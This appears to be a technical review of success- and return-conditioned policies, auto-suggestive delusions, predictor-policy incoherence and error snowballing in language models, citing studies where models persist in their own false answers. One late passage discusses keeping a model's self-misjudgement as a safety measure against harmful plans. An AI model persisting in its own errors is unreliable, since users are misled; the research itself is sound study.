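Despite the failures described so far, return conditioning is very conservative in one respect. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) considers episodes that either succeed or fail, and a model that exactly matches the demonstrators' action probabilities given success. He proves that such a model never succeeds less often than the demonstrators, even in a random environment.

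Russo also shows how large the improvement is. He measures how much the choice of action matters at each state by its *action-influence*, the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. This equals the relative gain from changing the present action alone. It also equals the χ² divergence between the new policy and the old one, a standard measure of how much they differ. For the commuter, action-influence is 0.0075/0.65², or about 0.018. Conditioning on success raises her chance of arriving on time from 65 to 66.2 per cent, a relative gain of 1.8 per cent.

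When the actions differ little, almost nothing happens. Russo's example has two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, which the demonstrators choose equally often. Conditioning on success gives them probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, and the success rate rises from 50 to 50.005 per cent. That is 1 per cent of the gain from always taking the better action. (Repeating the process on the model's own episodes can improve it further.)

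Rare actions also stay rare after conditioning on success. If the demonstrators succeed half the time, conditioning can at most double an action's probability, so an action they took 1 per cent of the time rises to at most 2 per cent, even if it always succeeds.

The guarantee is compatible with the gambling example because it applies only to the event the model conditions on. In that example, the demonstrators got a reward of exactly 1 in half of their episodes, and the conditioned model gets it in five sixths of its own. The model gets the reward the user asked for more often, but the user wanted a high average reward.

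The drawbridge example shows how much it matters which event a model is conditioned on. The main road has a reward of −1, and the river road has a reward of 0 or −10 with equal chances. Demonstrators who choose by tossing a coin average −3. Only the river road can give 0, so a model conditioned on a return of 0 always takes it and averages −5.

Russo describes a safer way to define success, which is to rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and label each episode a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. The main road then succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the river road 50 per cent. A model conditioned on this kind of success takes the river road 36 per cent of the time and averages a return of −2.43. This improves on the demonstrators but is still far from the −1 of always taking the main road.

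A higher threshold for success can bring larger gains, up to a point. Russo simulated a choice among 100 actions, 99 with volatile rewards averaging 0.5 and one with steady rewards averaging 0.9. Requiring a moderately high reward for success picked out the steady action much better than the safe definition did. With a very high threshold, the volatile actions passed more often than the steady one, and the model became worse than the demonstrators. Such a threshold favours actions that occasionally give very high rewards over those with a high average.

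Luck in the environment matters less when a language model writes text. Each new word is simply added to the ones before it, so a model that copies the choices in successful texts also reproduces the texts. Russo's analysis covers the common practice of sampling many answers from a model, keeping the correct ones and training on them. In that case, the demonstrator is the model before this training.

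*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the comparison to reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation, two methods that train chatbots on human preferences, and interprets both as conditioning on preferred outcomes. The comparison is loose. Russo groups direct preference optimisation with control as inference and other methods that weight actions by the exponential of a score. These methods differ mathematically from conditioning on a yes-or-no success.

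### Newer signals and the return of value functions

Researchers have since changed what these models condition on, and most of the changes that address bad decisions reintroduce a value function. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do not use one in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, but they mainly aim to improve efficiency. A return-to-go is a single number, yet it takes up as much of the transformer's input as a detailed description of the state. Their model, SlimDT, shortens the input sequence by a third by combining the return with the state information outside the sequence. It outperforms the standard Decision Transformer on robot control tasks, but it still learns which actions accompanied a return, so it can still imitate actions that were followed by high returns only by luck.

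*DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the return with a compressed description of the next few steps. Ni and colleagues argue that a single total describes the future poorly, because very different episodes can have the same total. Their model predicts the description from the recent past, then chooses an action that fits it. It learns from recordings without rewards, so at this stage it predicts what the demonstrators would do next and does the same. To make it pursue a particular reward, Ni and colleagues let it collect new episodes and train a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each action.

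An earlier model, *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023), learns value functions for states and actions from the data before training the transformer. It labels every recorded action with its *advantage*, the action's estimated value minus the value of the state, and conditions the transformer on this label. In use, another network estimates the highest advantage available in the present state, and the transformer generates an action to match. Because an action's value can average over what the environment might do, a gamble that succeeded by luck no longer gets a higher label than the same gamble when it failed.

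The values in ACT also depend on who is expected to take the later actions, which Gao and colleagues control with a setting. At 0.5, the values are calculated as if the demonstrators will make all the later choices. As the setting approaches 1, they are calculated as if whoever acts next will take the best action that the data support. A good first step then no longer gets a low value merely because the demonstrators usually followed it with poor ones.

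Yang and Zhang (2026) describe a different problem in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*. When they gave several existing models a range of target returns, the results often bore little relation to the targets. On a simulated running task, changing the target made almost no difference. Russo's analysis suggests a possible reason. In a long episode, a single action may have so little effect on the total return that even perfect conditioning would hardly change the action's probability.

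Their own model, Q-Align DT, keeps the return as its input but learns a value function, Q, alongside the policy. During training, they raise or lower the target return slightly and compare the two resulting actions. If the higher target leads to the action with the lower Q, they penalize the model. This lets the target control the quality of the action, and in their experiments the returns followed the targets much more closely.

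To train Q, Yang and Zhang add the recorded reward to the estimated value of the next step, which they calculate using the action their own model would take if given a higher target, not the one the demonstrator took. The value therefore includes a forecast of the model's own later behaviour, which the original Decision Transformer lacks. They prove that, as the target grows very large, the model chooses the action with the highest Q, as in an ordinary decision analysis, provided that the data cover every possible action.

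## When a model takes its own actions as evidence

Demonstrators often know things that the records of their behaviour leave out. A driver brakes because she sees a child at the kerb, but the log contains only her speed. A model trained on many such logs can infer from the braking that a child may be nearby, and it will usually be right as long as the driver is the one who brakes. But when the model is driving, its own braking is not evidence of a child. If it makes the inference anyway, it has what Ortega and colleagues call an *auto-suggestive delusion*.

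### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of these games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box the player opens, and o what the player finds.

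The model forecasts the expert's games as well as anyone could. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there, because this expert opens only the box with the prize. It then predicts a prize with probability 1, and this prediction is always correct.

When the model plays instead of the expert, it has no access to θ, so it picks a box at random, using its forecast of the expert. Suppose it picks box 1. If it updates as it did when the expert was playing, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2. Either way, it predicts a prize with probability 1, but it will find a frog half the time.

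The mistake is to condition on the choice. *Conditioning* on an action treats it as evidence about its causes as well as its effects. *Intervening*, written do(a), means setting the action and updating only on what follows from it. The model chose without knowing θ, so each arrangement should keep its probability of 1/2, and

P(prize | do(box 1)) = P(θ = 1) × 1 + P(θ = 2) × 0 = 1/2.

After the player has looked inside the box, the two methods give these posteriors:

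Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have made this choice if θ were true. This factor provides real evidence about θ when the expert made the choice, but when the model made it, using the factor mistakes the model's choice for the expert's.

| After the model opens box 1 | Conditioning | Intervening |
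|---|---|---|
| Probability of a prize, before looking inside | 1 | 1/2 |
| Probability that the prize is in box 2, after finding a frog | undefined (0/0) | 1 |

Conditioning gives no answer after a frog because the model had already assigned a frog probability zero. The error also occurs with an imperfect expert. If the expert opened the right box 90 per cent of the time, conditioning would predict a prize with probability 0.9, but the correct probability would still be 1/2.

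The records alone do not show which method is right. Suppose a host waits for the player to choose and then hides the prize in the chosen box. The records would look exactly the same, but the choice would now cause the prize's location, and a player who opened box 1 could be certain of finding it there. To intervene, a model therefore has to know what causes what, as well as the probabilities. (Evidential and causal decision theory divide over a related question.)

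Suppose the commuter now listens to the traffic report. She takes the bus on the six mornings in ten when the road is clear, and cycles when it is jammed. The bus is on time on 90 per cent of the mornings she takes it. A model that copies her without access to the report, and conditions on its own choice of the bus, also predicts a 90 per cent chance of being on time. The correct figure is 60 per cent, because the model takes the bus on clear and jammed mornings alike.

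### Repeated choices

In a longer episode, the model acts, sees a result, and acts again, while the hidden fact θ stays the same. Ortega and colleagues show that its past actions should enter as interventions and its past observations as ordinary evidence:

P(next action | do(past actions), past observations) = Σ P(next action | θ, past) × P(θ | do(past actions), past observations),

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. Each term is what the expert would do if θ were true, weighted by how probable θ is in light of the results alone. A simple way to draw an action from this mixture is to draw one value of θ from the posterior and then do what the expert would do if it were true. This is *Thompson sampling*, which researchers often present as a rule of thumb for balancing exploration against reward. Here it follows from treating one's own actions as interventions.

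Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers. The best lever paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knew the best lever pulled it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Models that imitated this expert without knowing the best lever played three 20-round games with conditioning and three with intervening. With conditioning, the models settled on the best lever in one game, pulled the same wrong lever in 19 rounds of another, and pulled a different wrong lever in 14 rounds of the third. With intervening, they tried several levers in each game and then settled on the best one, which they pulled in 14 of the last 15 rounds combined.

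Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why conditioning on the model's own actions goes wrong. A payout from a lever multiplies the odds that it is the best one, compared with any particular alternative, by 0.75/0.25, or 3, and a failure divides them by 3. A model that also conditions on having pulled the lever multiplies the odds by a further 0.6/0.1, or 6, because the expert pulls the best lever six times as often as any other. A payout then multiplies the odds by 18 and a failure multiplies them by 2, so the model grows more confident in the lever even when the pull fails.

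A model can have correct beliefs and still choose badly. Suppose a mountain guide tests the ice on a lake each morning, crosses when it is thick and walks round when it is thin. A model that imitates him without testing the ice gives thick ice a probability of 1/2. With Thompson sampling, it draws "thick" on half of its mornings and crosses. Its belief is accurate, but on those mornings it acts as the guide would if he knew the ice was thick. A careful walker with the same belief would go round or test the ice. Ortega and colleagues point out that the policy comes to match the expert's under broad conditions, but a walker who falls through the ice cannot continue learning.

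### Choosing a goal

A request for a particular outcome can mislead a model in the same way. Suppose crossing the lake takes ten minutes and walking round it takes an hour, and every ten-minute trip in the guide's records took place on thick ice. If the user asks for a ten-minute trip, a model that conditions on the request becomes certain, before taking a step, that the ice is thick, and it walks onto the lake every time. But the user chose the goal without looking at the ice, so the request is no evidence of its thickness. Ortega and colleagues say that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on it gives the model false information about the hidden fact.

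This differs from the lucky gambles that return-conditioned models copy, because the guide never gambled. The records satisfy the condition that Paster and colleagues give for a goal a model can reliably reach. Everyone who stepped onto the lake got across, so learning that a trip took ten minutes adds no information about what happened after the first step. But their argument relies on the environment responding to the model as it did to the demonstrators. That fails here, because the guide stepped onto the lake only when it would hold him.

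### Training a model to tell the difference

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that teaches a model to treat its own actions as interventions. The trainer picks θ at random and shows it to an expert but not to the model. At each step, the model gives probabilities for the expert's next action and samples its own action from them. The game continues from the model's action. The expert also reveals what they would have done, but this is used only to score the model, which receives a logarithmic penalty based on the probability it gave to the expert's action. Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual teaching* because it scores the model on an action that nobody took. For observations, they use *factual teaching*, the usual penalty for a forecast of what actually happened.

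This works because the model cannot see θ, so its actions in the training games never depend on θ. The factor P(a | θ) is therefore the same for every θ and cancels out, so forecasts that ignore it get the lowest penalties. In the box game, the model opens box 1 many times, finds a frog in half of these games, and learns to predict a prize with probability 1/2.

DAgger, an older imitation method, also has an expert choose actions for situations that the learner has got itself into. This prepares the learner for situations that an expert would rarely reach. If the learner could predict the expert exactly, DAgger would add little, but the delusion would remain, because even a perfect model of the expert in the box game has it.

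Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is present throughout. If the trainer has only recordings, the method fails when the model picks a different action from the recorded one, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened after the model's action. The trainer can't switch to another recording that starts with that action, since the hidden fact θ may have been different in that episode. More recordings don't help, because θ influenced every choice in them. Ortega and colleagues described this as an open problem in 2021.

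The method also multiplies what a model has to learn. In a conversation, a word from the user is evidence and the same word from the model is an intervention, so the model needs to treat them as different symbols. Three yes-or-no symbols have 8 possible histories, or 64 if either party could have produced each one. (Ortega and colleagues compare marking one's own actions in this way to the efference copy.)

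No delusion arises if nothing hidden influenced the demonstrators' choices, as with the commuter who chooses her transport before learning anything about the road. P(a | θ) is then the same for clear and jammed roads. The delusion also doesn't arise if the model can see θ, because its own choice then adds no information about θ. Even when θ is hidden at first, strong evidence soon outweighs the error. In the lever game, if a failure counted 100 to 1 against a lever, conditioning on the pull would only reduce this to about 17 to 1, and the model would quickly try another lever. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical problems to be like this, because what the model observes often reveals the hidden fact.

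### A padlock with five unknown switches

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a padlock game to produce the delusion in a trained network. The padlock has 15 switches and opens when they match a secret code. The player flips one switch per turn. The first ten bits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code and flip only the switches that are wrong. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the first ten bits but not the last five.

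Douglas and colleagues illustrate the error with a smaller lock that has three unknown switches, all set to 0. A model that flips them one after another has tried 000, 100, 110 and 111, only four of the eight combinations. Yet the model predicts with near certainty that the lock will open after the last flip, because an expert would flip all three switches only if the code ended in 111.

Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion as the KL divergence between the model's probability that the lock would open next and the correct probability. After training on the experts' games, the divergence was 1.39. This is about log 4, the value for a model that is certain of success when the correct probability is one in four. They then let the model play, labelled each game as a success or a failure, and trained it further on these games. The divergence fell to 0.18.

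The extra training works for much the same reason as counterfactual teaching, but it doesn't need an expert. Unlike the experts' flips, the model's own flips can't depend on the code, so the records of its games show how often a flip opens the lock when the player doesn't know the code. In these records, conditioning on a flip gives the same answer as intervening on it. The method needs only real outcomes and a code that changes at random from game to game.

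The retrained model was much better at judging its chances, which is good evidence that real outcomes correct the false belief. But it was hardly better at opening the lock, succeeding in 17.1 per cent of games, up from 16.3 per cent. A model that learns it doesn't know the code still has to find it. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this knowledge could lead the model to keep trying other combinations, but a gain of 0.8 percentage points is weak evidence that it made better choices this way. A model trained only on random play succeeded in 0.05 per cent of games, so nearly all of the skill came from the experts' records.

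Training a model on its own output without real outcomes can have the opposite effect. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a language model's text to its own training data will only confirm the model's delusions. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes something similar in models that learned addition from their own solutions. Their accuracy on problems they had got wrong fell further with each round of training. They could still solve new problems well as long as the share of wrong solutions stayed below a threshold.

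### Language models that persist in an error

A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece becomes input for the next, so the model is always observing its own actions. Ortega and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos, and offers cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, most people who named a paper's author had seen the paper. A model that conditions on its own guess therefore assigns a higher probability to Maxwell being the author, and this affects the text it generates next.

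These examples are imaginary, but researchers soon found similar behaviour. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models answered yes or no in the first word more than 95 per cent of the time. They were often wrong, and then supported their answers with false claims. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 was composite, with factors 13 and 745, but denied in a separate conversation that 13 was a factor. When checked in separate conversations, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent.

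Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a transformer cannot test whether a large number is prime in a single step, so its first word is a guess and the rest of the answer has to be consistent with it. Asking the models to reason before answering made them far more accurate. An auto-suggestive delusion could account for some of the mistakes, since people who say a number isn't prime have usually checked, and the model may treat its own statement as the same kind of evidence. But even if the model is convinced that 9677 has factors, it has no reason to accept 13 as one of them if it can tell that 13 isn't. The need for a consistent answer explains the claim about 13 better than a false belief about 9677 does.

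Later experiments put errors into a model's record of its own output to see how they affected its later answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with totals containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old error did not make later answers count as wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free record but still got worse as the errors increased.

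This is strong evidence that errors in the record cause further errors, but they cannot do so by giving the model a false belief about a hidden fact in the task. The list and the last total are both in the model's input, and a wrong sum in turn 40 reveals nothing about the correct sum in turn 100. The hidden fact would have to be about the writer. A page full of wrong sums usually comes from someone careless, whose next sum may well be wrong too. Sinha and colleagues suggest something close to this when they describe the models as drifting towards a personality that makes errors. They also compare the effect to the way models pick up a task from examples in their input, which requires no belief about anyone.

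Planted errors may not affect a model the way its own errors do. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), when a user inserts an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply, the model typically calls the word unintentional, which is correct. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) claims to present the first causal test that uses whole responses generated by the model itself and no further training. It attributes the snowballing of errors to the model's conditioning on its own output, and reports that errors snowball faster in bigger models.

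*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest match to the box game. The researchers asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again, either showing its first answer or replacing it with "xx". Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it. The answer came from the model's own probabilities, so it gave no new evidence about the city, just as the choice of box 1 gave no evidence about the prize. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the result to a drive to stay consistent with earlier commitments.

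### Whose error it is

A model with auto-suggestive delusion fails to mark its own statements as its own, so the delusion by itself would lead the model to treat them like anyone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this indirectly by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Among 14 models that answer without reasoning first, those that could correct an error in the user's message mostly failed to correct it in their own reply. On average, their accuracy was 64.5 per cent lower when the error was in the reply. The models did distinguish the two cases, but they gave their own text more weight when they should have given it less.

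Tsui traces the difference to training data. Half or more of the examples in ordinary instruction data contain no correcting words such as "wait" or "however", whereas the median example contained 30 in one set of data from reasoning models and 170 in another. When Tsui trained one model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, the gap shrank by 76 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89 per cent without any training. In human writing, "wait" often signals that the writer has noticed a mistake, so a model that predicts such a writer will go on to correct it. The same kind of inference may explain why the model kept to its error before the word was added.

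The test can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of starting a new turn, because an error in the user's message is also followed by a fresh reply. It also uses planted errors, so the 64.5 per cent figure doesn't show how often models miss their own. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of these errors that the models knew enough to catch, since it is unclear whether they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

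Other explanations don't involve inference about the writer. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that wrong text in the input strengthens associations the model learned in training, much as a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. This effect is hard to distinguish from a delusion, because a network could be using learned associations to estimate the probability of the next word given everything before it.

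*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines how errors begin in 18 models. In the instruction-tuned models, between 16 and 47 per cent of false answers began when the model still gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2. That probability could be split among several wordings, leaving each less likely than a single wrong word. This happens before the model has any output of its own to condition on, so it can explain the first error but not why the model persists in it.

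The delusion account predicts that making a model larger will not help by itself, since even a perfect model of the training data has the delusion. The findings on size are mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that scale did not reduce the effect, and the rate of commitment failures rose with size. But in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), errors inserted into a model's reasoning reduced success by an average of 78.1 per cent in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7 per cent in larger ones. The average for larger models excludes the reasoning model R1, whose success rate fell only a little.

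Reasoning models are less affected by their own errors in several of these tests. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did just as well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for right answers, as in the padlock experiment. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the comparison in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained models to correct artificial errors and found little improvement, mainly because these errors differed from the ones the models made themselves. The models often repeated their own mistakes even after identifying them.

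But the success of reinforcement learning does not show that it removes a delusion. Sinha and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 models also discard their reasoning from earlier turns, so their old answers may simply influence them less. Removing the earlier turns from the input also helped models that don't reason. A sharper test would compare a guess about something writers usually know, such as who wrote a paper, with a guess about something nobody could know, such as how a coin will land. After guessing, a model that mistakes its own words for those of a knowledgeable writer should become more confident about the author but not about the coin.

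## When a model expects its later choices to be someone else's

A model with an auto-suggestive delusion is wrong about a fact that is already settled, but a model can also be wrong about its own later choices. Suppose a model learns chess from weak players, who sometimes sacrifice a piece and then waste the attack. It may avoid the sacrifice because those players usually lost after it, even if the model itself would have continued correctly. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

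### The three-cards game

Douglas and colleagues illustrate the error with a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. If the player starts with a heart, they win half the time, whatever they choose next. Every other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose every card at random. After an opening diamond, they win one game in four, because they have to pick two more diamonds by chance. After an opening heart, they win one game in two. Among the winners,

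P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

A model conditioned on winning therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, it always plays two more diamonds, because every winner who opened with a diamond did the same. The model would win every game if it always opened with a diamond, but it chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the other two.

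The model wins 2/3 of its games, compared with 3/8 for the random players, so conditioning has helped overall. But it has made the first move worse, since a player who tossed a coin for the first card and then continued as the model does would win 3/4 of the time.

The error grows with the length of the game. If winning with diamonds required ten diamonds in a row, the conditioned model would open with a diamond only once in 257 games, although after doing so it would play the other nine without a mistake.

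Douglas and colleagues compare this to the delusion, treating the player's policy as the hidden factor. Suppose one player in ten is an expert who always plays diamonds, and the rest choose at random. An opening diamond raises the probability that the player is an expert from 10 per cent to only 18 per cent, so the player is still probably random. The conditioned model opens with a diamond 49 per cent of the time. More data would not help, because the model already predicts these players accurately. In the original game, though, every player follows the same policy and nothing about them is hidden. The model's only error is to predict its own later cards as if those players would choose them.

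### Retraining on wins

The remedy is to train the model on its own games. Suppose it plays many games and is then trained to copy the ones it won. It wins every game it opens with a diamond and half of those it opens with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that it opens with a diamond rather than a heart.

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
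| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

To define incoherence, Douglas and colleagues write G(π) for the policy that results from conditioning a policy π on success. The incoherence of π is

κ(π) = Σₛ KL(G(π)(a | s) ‖ π(a | s)),

where the sum runs over all states. It is zero when conditioning on success would not change the policy. In the three-cards game, leaving out positions from which nobody can win, it is 1.44 for the random players and 0.06 for the model conditioned on winning.

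Incoherence does not measure forecasting error. An opening diamond always wins in the conditioned model's own games, so a model that learns from those games forecasts correctly, but the incoherence is still above zero. Any policy that never varies its actions has zero incoherence, however bad it is, because its successes contain the same actions as its failures. For example, a policy of always opening with a heart wins only half the time.

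Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning nevertheless leads to an optimal policy. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, actions and steps, a fixed starting state, and a yes-or-no reward that depends only on the final state and action. The first policy must give every action some probability in every state, and each round must compute the conditional probabilities exactly. Then there is an optimal policy π* such that KL(π* ‖ πₖ) approaches zero as the number of rounds k grows, and the incoherence approaches zero as well. In the three-cards game this divergence is 1.10 for the conditioned model and 0.22 after three rounds of retraining. (The paper's appendix writes the divergence the other way round. That version would be infinite in every round, because the model never entirely stops playing hearts.)

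The proof starts with a single choice. Each round shifts the odds towards the best action, as repeated inference did for the commuter, and the probability of every worse action falls towards zero. For longer episodes, the proof works backwards from the last choice, which settles first. The choice before it settles next, because its success rate depends only on later choices, which are already settling.

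One claim in the proof, that actions which are equally good in the end keep their original odds, is true only for a single choice. Suppose that an opening heart always won. Both openings would then be optimal, but the first round of conditioning would shift the odds from even to four to one in favour of hearts, because random players lose after three out of four opening diamonds. Later rounds would leave these odds unchanged. The model would always win, consistent with the theorem, but it would keep a preference for hearts caused by the demonstrators' mistakes.

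*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves convergence for a wider class of problems, including ones with rewards at every step and no fixed end. The process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. Brun and Sun credit Štrupl and colleagues with an earlier proof for an equivalent method, and add limits on how many rounds are needed. Once the model has learned to complete its diamonds, the three-cards game is a single choice between a certain win and an even chance of winning. Brun and Sun's formula then guarantees a winning rate of 99 per cent within eight more rounds, and it actually takes seven. Progress is much slower when the options are close. If two actions succeed 50.5 and 49.5 per cent of the time and are equally likely to be chosen at first, it takes 110 rounds before the model chooses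 the better one with 90 per cent probability.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies models that retrain on many requested goals or returns. It shows that their policies change continuously as randomness is added to a deterministic environment, so a small amount does only limited harm.

The assumption of exact conditional probabilities is demanding. In the ten-card game, the conditioned model rarely opens with a diamond. If it retrains on 100 of its wins, there is a 46 per cent chance that none opened with a diamond. In that case, a model that copied those wins exactly would never open with a diamond again.

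### The tic-tac-toe experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on tic-tac-toe with a small transformer. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on victory, and let it play against an opponent that moved at random. They then trained it on 10,000 of its own games and repeated the process. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The results are averages over four runs. They measured incoherence as the KL divergence of the conditioned model's moves from the unconditioned model's.

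| | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned, moving first: score | 0.7125 | 0.8225 | 0.8325 |
| Conditioned, moving first: incoherence | 4.48 | 4.05 | 4.63 |
| Conditioned, moving second: score | 0.615 | 0.6775 | 0.6825 |
| Conditioned, moving second: incoherence | 6.06 | 5.20 | 5.68 |
| Unconditioned, moving first: score | 0.5725 | 0.725 | 0.7675 |

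The conditioned model's scores rose in every round, mostly in the first. The incoherence fell and then rose again, ending higher than it began in games where the model moved first. Douglas and colleagues point out that their theory guarantees a fall only in the limit. The three-cards game shows why, since the first card's share of the incoherence rises slightly, from 0.057 to 0.059, before it starts to fall. The experiment is good evidence that retraining improves play, but weak evidence that the improvement came from removing incoherence, because copying successful games should improve even a coherent policy.

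The training data, which did not come from actual players, may have made the original problem worse. If each possible game counts once, a move that wins immediately accounts for one game, while a move that delays the win can account for many. A model conditioned on victory would then often pass up an immediate win, because most of the winning games in its data continue from the other moves.

### A wrong forecast or a price on good play

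A wrong forecast could explain the model's opening move, but an agent with no false beliefs would open in exactly the same way if it were penalized for departing from random play.

Suppose three diamonds earn a reward of 0, any sequence that starts with a heart earns log 1/2, or −0.69, and every losing sequence earns minus infinity. The agent's score is its expected reward minus a penalty, the KL divergence of its play from random play. An agent that opens with a diamond must follow it with two more, which adds log 4, or 1.39, to the penalty because random players do this only a quarter of the time. An agent that opens with a heart loses 0.69 in reward but can play the other cards at random without adding to the penalty. The heart is better by log 2, so the best policy plays it first at odds of two to one. This policy scores −0.98, compared with −1.04 for opening each way half the time and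 −2.08 for always playing diamonds. The best score equals a random player's log-probability of success, as control as inference predicts.

Correcting the forecast shows how much the forecast and conditioning each contribute, although the model's play cannot show which description is right. Suppose the model starts from even odds on the first card, as before, but correctly predicts that it will complete any run of diamonds it begins. An opening diamond then wins with probability 1, and conditioning gives it a probability of 2/3. The wrong forecast accounts for the fall in that probability from 2/3 to 1/3. Even with the correct forecast, the model still opens with a heart 1/3 of the time, because conditioning does not rule out an action that sometimes succeeds.

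The forecast matters more to a model that always takes the action with the highest chance of success. Such a model would always play a heart if it forecast that its later play would be like the random players', and always play a diamond if it forecast its own play correctly.

Whether the prediction or the objective is at fault depends on what the user wants. A user who only wants to win has no reason to penalize the model for playing differently from a random player. For that user the objective is wrong, and the prediction of 1/4 for what the model will do is wrong too. A user who wants the model to stay close to its demonstrators may accept the penalty, and then opening with a diamond a third of the time is not a mistake.

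Retraining fits both descriptions. After k rounds of conditioning, counting the first, the odds of an opening diamond are (1/4)/(1/2)ᵏ, the same as for an agent with k times the reward and the original penalty. After training once on its own games, the model correctly forecasts what follows a diamond. Further rounds only give winning more weight relative to the habits of random players.

### From a model of demonstrators to a model of itself

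Training a model on its own output changes whose actions its probabilities describe. In the three-cards game, they describe the random players at first, and then the conditioned model once the model has been trained on that model's games. But when the new model is conditioned on winning, it plays diamonds more often than the previous version did in those games. Its probabilities therefore describe the previous version's play, and they match its own only when conditioning no longer changes them.

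The tic-tac-toe results show the first step of this process. Before retraining, the conditioned model scored 0.7125 when it moved first. After one round of retraining, the unconditioned model scored 0.725, so it had learned to play about as well as the conditioned model it was copying. It had not trained on games where it moved second, and its unconditioned score in those games stayed near 0.33.

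Most reinforcement learning keeps the gap small by collecting new episodes after each update. Russo shows how this relates to copying one's own successes. If a model takes one small training step on its successful episodes and then collects new ones, the step points in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that adjusts a network to raise its expected reward. Only the size of the step differs. If the model takes many steps on the same episodes, it instead moves towards the conditioned version of the policy that produced them. (Some agents learn a separate model of their own policy.)

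The same training reduced the delusion in the padlock experiment. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep both errors, because a model that misjudges which complex plans it could carry out would be less able to do certain kinds of harm. Their theorem suggests that this protection would weaken as soon as the model trained on its own successes.

### Penalised training as Bayesian updating

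A language model that has only learned to predict text is a model of demonstrators, namely the people who wrote the text. Developers then commonly train it on its own output by reinforcement learning, and often add a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. The training maximises

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a complete text, r its reward, π₀ the pretrained model and β the strength of the penalty.

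Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the penalty does. Without it, the best policy produces only the text with the highest reward, or a few texts if several tie. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*, and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. With the penalty, the best policy is a Bayesian posterior like the one in control as inference, with the pretrained model as the prior:

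π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

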